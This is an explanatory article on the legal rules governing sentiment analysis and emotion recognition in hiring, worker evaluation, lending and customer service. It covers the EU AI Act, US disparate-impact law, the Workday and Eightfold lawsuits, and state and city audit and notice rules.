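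A company that wants to know what its customers think can ask them for a rating and have people read the comments, instead of using sentiment analysis. When an LLM rates a whole job application, the employer has no separate sentiment score to drop, but it can have the LLM check for specific evidence, such as whether the applicant has managed a budget. This leaves less room for tone to affect the result.

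## What the law requires

Few laws mention sentiment analysis. A company's legal obligations depend on where it operates, whether its software scores voice or written text, and whether the score affects an applicant, a worker, a borrower or a customer. Several of the main rules changed during 2026.

### Voices and written text in the EU

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only software that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A call centre can't use voice recognition to track whether its employees sound angry, but it can track its customers' anger. The ban doesn't cover software that infers emotions from written text, as the law firm CMS explains.

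The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work applies to employers and software suppliers, from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* describes an exception for training, under which a call centre may use the software to coach its staff if it doesn't share the results with human resources.

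The EU's Court of Justice could reject the exemption for text, because the Commission's guidelines aren't binding. The ban's wording, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, covers systems that "infer emotions" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit to biometric data from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system.

Software that the ban doesn't cover may still count as high-risk under the Act. Systems for hiring, evaluating workers and judging people's creditworthiness generally do. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to check their training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Employers that use these systems will have to tell applicants and workers. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports.

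The amendment kept the ban on emotion recognition. It also gave companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could make it easier to compare groups.

| What the software scores | Applicants and workers | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a voice or face | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
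| Sentiment in written text | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 if it affects hiring or evaluation | Allowed, usually with no high-risk duties |

Older EU discrimination law applies to all four areas. It prohibits neutral practices that put people of one race or sex at a particular disadvantage without a good reason, at work and in services to customers.

### Disparate-impact claims in the US

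The US has no federal ban like the EU's. An applicant harmed by a biased score would usually rely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can violate Title VII by using a neutral test, even if it doesn't intend to discriminate. Congress added rules for these disparate-impact claims to the Act in 1991.

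A claim has three steps. Take the invented cover-letter classifier that passed 10% of group A and 6.9% of group B.

1. The applicant has to show that a particular practice, here the sentiment score, causes the disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the score is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact, such as using only the work test.

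The applicant has to show unequal results. Proof that the classifier misread someone's letter is not required, and would not be enough on its own. The same classifier would therefore be harder to challenge at the lenient cut-off, where group B's selection rate was 84% of group A's.

The four-fifths rule comes from the EEOC's guidelines, not from Title VII, so it doesn't bind courts. An employer with a ratio of 0.84 can still lose a case, and one with a ratio of 0.69 can win by showing that the score measures something the job requires.

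Other laws cover age and disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which is why the complaint against Intuit and HireVue concerns captions as well as scoring. It restricts medical tests before a job offer too, so an employer would take a serious legal risk by using interview answers to screen applicants for depression.

### Why an employer can't just add the points back

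Since 1991, it has been illegal for employers to "adjust the scores of" employment tests or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, in the words of the statute quoted by Mondaq. Congress was reacting to race norming, in which an applicant's reported score depended on how they compared with others of the same race. The law rules out the obvious remedy for the cover-letter classifier, adding 0.03 to every score in group B, if the groups are defined by any of those characteristics.

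The ban applies even if the 0.03 is entirely the classifier's mistake. An employer can legally correct the mistake by changing how the software scores everyone, for instance by setting a biased word's value to zero in a lexicon. The employer can also stop using the score.

HireVue penalises gaps between groups when it trains its models, a practice that is harder to classify. The finished model applies the same formula to everyone, so no applicant's score depends directly on their race or sex. But the developer chose that formula partly to narrow the gaps between groups, and the federal government has become much more hostile to choices made for that reason.

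### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI hiring tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow employers to be held liable for unequal results without any likely intent to discriminate. The opinion would presume that hiring tests are related to the job and require an employer to show only that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose. An employer might meet that standard by saying it wants cheerful staff, without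 evidence that applicants who write cheerful letters are cheerful at work.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues mainly that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself illegal discrimination.

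Burrows replies that disparate-impact law protects qualified people of every background, and that existing civil rights law is one of the few checks on automated hiring until Congress passes a new law. That seems the better argument for sentiment scores, because removing a word unrelated to the job makes a test more accurate without giving anyone a preference. The New Haven objection is stronger against an employer that keeps adjusting an accurate test until the groups' results match.

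The opinion doesn't bind courts, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The opinion also doesn't change age discrimination law. Law360 reports that the EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines has reached the White House for review. Rescinding them would remove the four-fifths rule but not the three-step test, which is in the Act itself.

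Attorneys general from 14 states responded to the opinion in September 2026 with joint guidance that disparate-impact claims remain valid under state and federal law, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). The retreat means that workers will have to rely more on state agencies and private lawsuits.

### Workday and Eightfold

The best-known private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Four job applicants say that Workday's screening software discriminated against them and others by race, age or disability. The law firm Akin explains that an earlier ruling let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, because the employers may have delegated rejecting applicants to its software.

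On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law to continue, including for people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its hiring software from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin also kept the disability claim of an applicant who alleges that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another applicant's new race claim and a claim that Workday was liable for using the software to hire its own staff.

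The age claims have advanced the furthest. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue them together. Workday argues that the federal age law doesn't allow applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have agreed, as HR Dive notes. Lin rejected the argument and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

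In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs say that Eightfold compiled data on applicants and labeled them, for example, as a "team player" or "introvert" without the notice and consent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The Act also gives people the right to see and dispute reports about themselves. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only supplies software for employers' internal use, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports. In October, Mills still described the question as open.

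Both lawsuits could affect sentiment analysis, though neither depends on it. If software can discriminate by treating medical leave as a sign of illness, lowering a score because an answer mentions blindness could be illegal for similar reasons. A win against Eightfold could give applicants a way to see their scores and challenge them, which D.K. lacked.

### City and state rules

State and city rules differ most on whether an employer must test its software. The table gives each rule's effective date.

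| Place | Bias audit | Notice | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City (July 2023) | Every year, by an independent auditor, with published results | 10 business days before use | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Illinois (January 2026) | Not required | Employers must say that they use AI | Employers are liable for discriminatory effects |
| California (October 2025) | Not required, but testing counts as evidence | Separate privacy rules require it from January 2027 | Employers and vendors acting for them can be liable |
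| Colorado (January 2027) | Not required | Required if software materially influences the decision | Existing discrimination law applies, and contracts can't shift the cost of a party's own discrimination |

New York's audit is the strictest of these requirements, but it can miss bias that a small score gap causes. For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. If the two groups of cover letters are the same size, that median is 0.485, and 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above it, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only people above the strict cut-off, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.69. The audit also covers only race, ethnicity and sex, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

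The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and the city has since started its own investigations and issued its first real fines, according to Mills.

Illinois also has an older law that requires employers to get applicants' consent before AI analyses a video interview.

Colorado, by contrast, has narrowed its AI law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The AI company xAI sued to block the act, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It focuses on notice, records and human review, and xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

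### Loan requests

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex, age and several other traits. A model that lowers borrowers' scores for writing "God bless you" comes close to scoring them on their religion directly. A penalty for wording that is merely more common in one racial group is harder to challenge, because the borrower would need a disparate-impact claim. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing such claims from its rules under the Act.

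The Act also requires a lender to give rejected applicants specific reasons, either in the rejection or on request. "Your score was too low" is not enough. If the wording of the loan request was a main reason, the lender would have to say so.

Colorado's new law will cover lending as well as jobs (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026). None of these rules helps a mining company whose annual report scores too low because it contains the word "mine".

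### Three scores under the law

Suppose an applicant speaks a dialect in a recorded interview, and an employer rejects her because the transcript gets a low sentiment score. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines would allow the score if the software used only her words, but would not allow Autoview's "positive emotion" score, which came from faces and intonation. From December 2027, the supplier would have to check the software's training data for bias.

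In the US, the applicant could bring a disparate-impact claim, but dialect is not itself a protected trait, so she would have to link it to race or national origin. She would also need the results of other applicants, perhaps more than a thousand from each group, and she knows only her own. If an LLM rated her whole interview, there would be no separate sentiment score to challenge, but Title VII lets a court treat a decision process as one practice when its parts can't be separated.

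In the EU, the clearest case is a call-centre worker's tone score, which an employer can't use to set pay. The employer could still score a transcript of the worker's words, or score the customer's voice and hold the worker responsible for the result, because neither method infers the worker's emotions from the worker's voice. Both methods would probably count as high-risk from December 2027, because they are used to evaluate workers.

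The EU ban doesn't protect workers at call centres in Britain, such as those Pannini and Benassi surveyed, though British discrimination law covers practices that disadvantage people because of disability or national origin. In the US, tone scoring is generally legal, but a worker could bring a Title VII claim if it lowered pay for people with foreign accents. New York City's audit rule covers hiring and promotion, so it would not apply to tone scoring used to set a monthly bonus.

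Customers have the least protection. Suppose a hotel's software labels a Black guest's complaint as neutral and nobody replies. US law forbids hotels to discriminate by race, but the guest would probably have to show that the hotel did so on purpose. In the EU, a guest could claim indirect discrimination without proving intent. In both places, the guest would also have to find out that software had misread the complaint, which is hard to tell from the lack of a reply.

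### Should the law cover text and complaints?

The argument for extending the EU's ban to text starts with the Act's preamble, which says the software is unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The same problem arises with text, where understatement can be misread just as a flat voice can. Employers can also easily avoid the present ban by turning speech into text before scoring it.

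A rule based on what a score is used to decide would work better than a ban on all text sentiment analysis. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems already work roughly this way for jobs and credit. A ban would be too broad, because it would cover a manager's dashboard of staff survey comments as well as software that cuts people's bonuses. It would also miss an LLM that rates a worker from 1 to 10 without calculating a sentiment score.

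Software that screens complaints is harder to regulate. Most complaints are about small things, and a general duty to test for bias would require companies to ask customers about their race or disability, or guess. That probably isn't justified when a hotel might overlook a complaint about cold soup, but it might be when a hospital could overlook a complaint about a patient's pain. The law could at least require hospital staff to read a random sample of the comments that the software did not flag.
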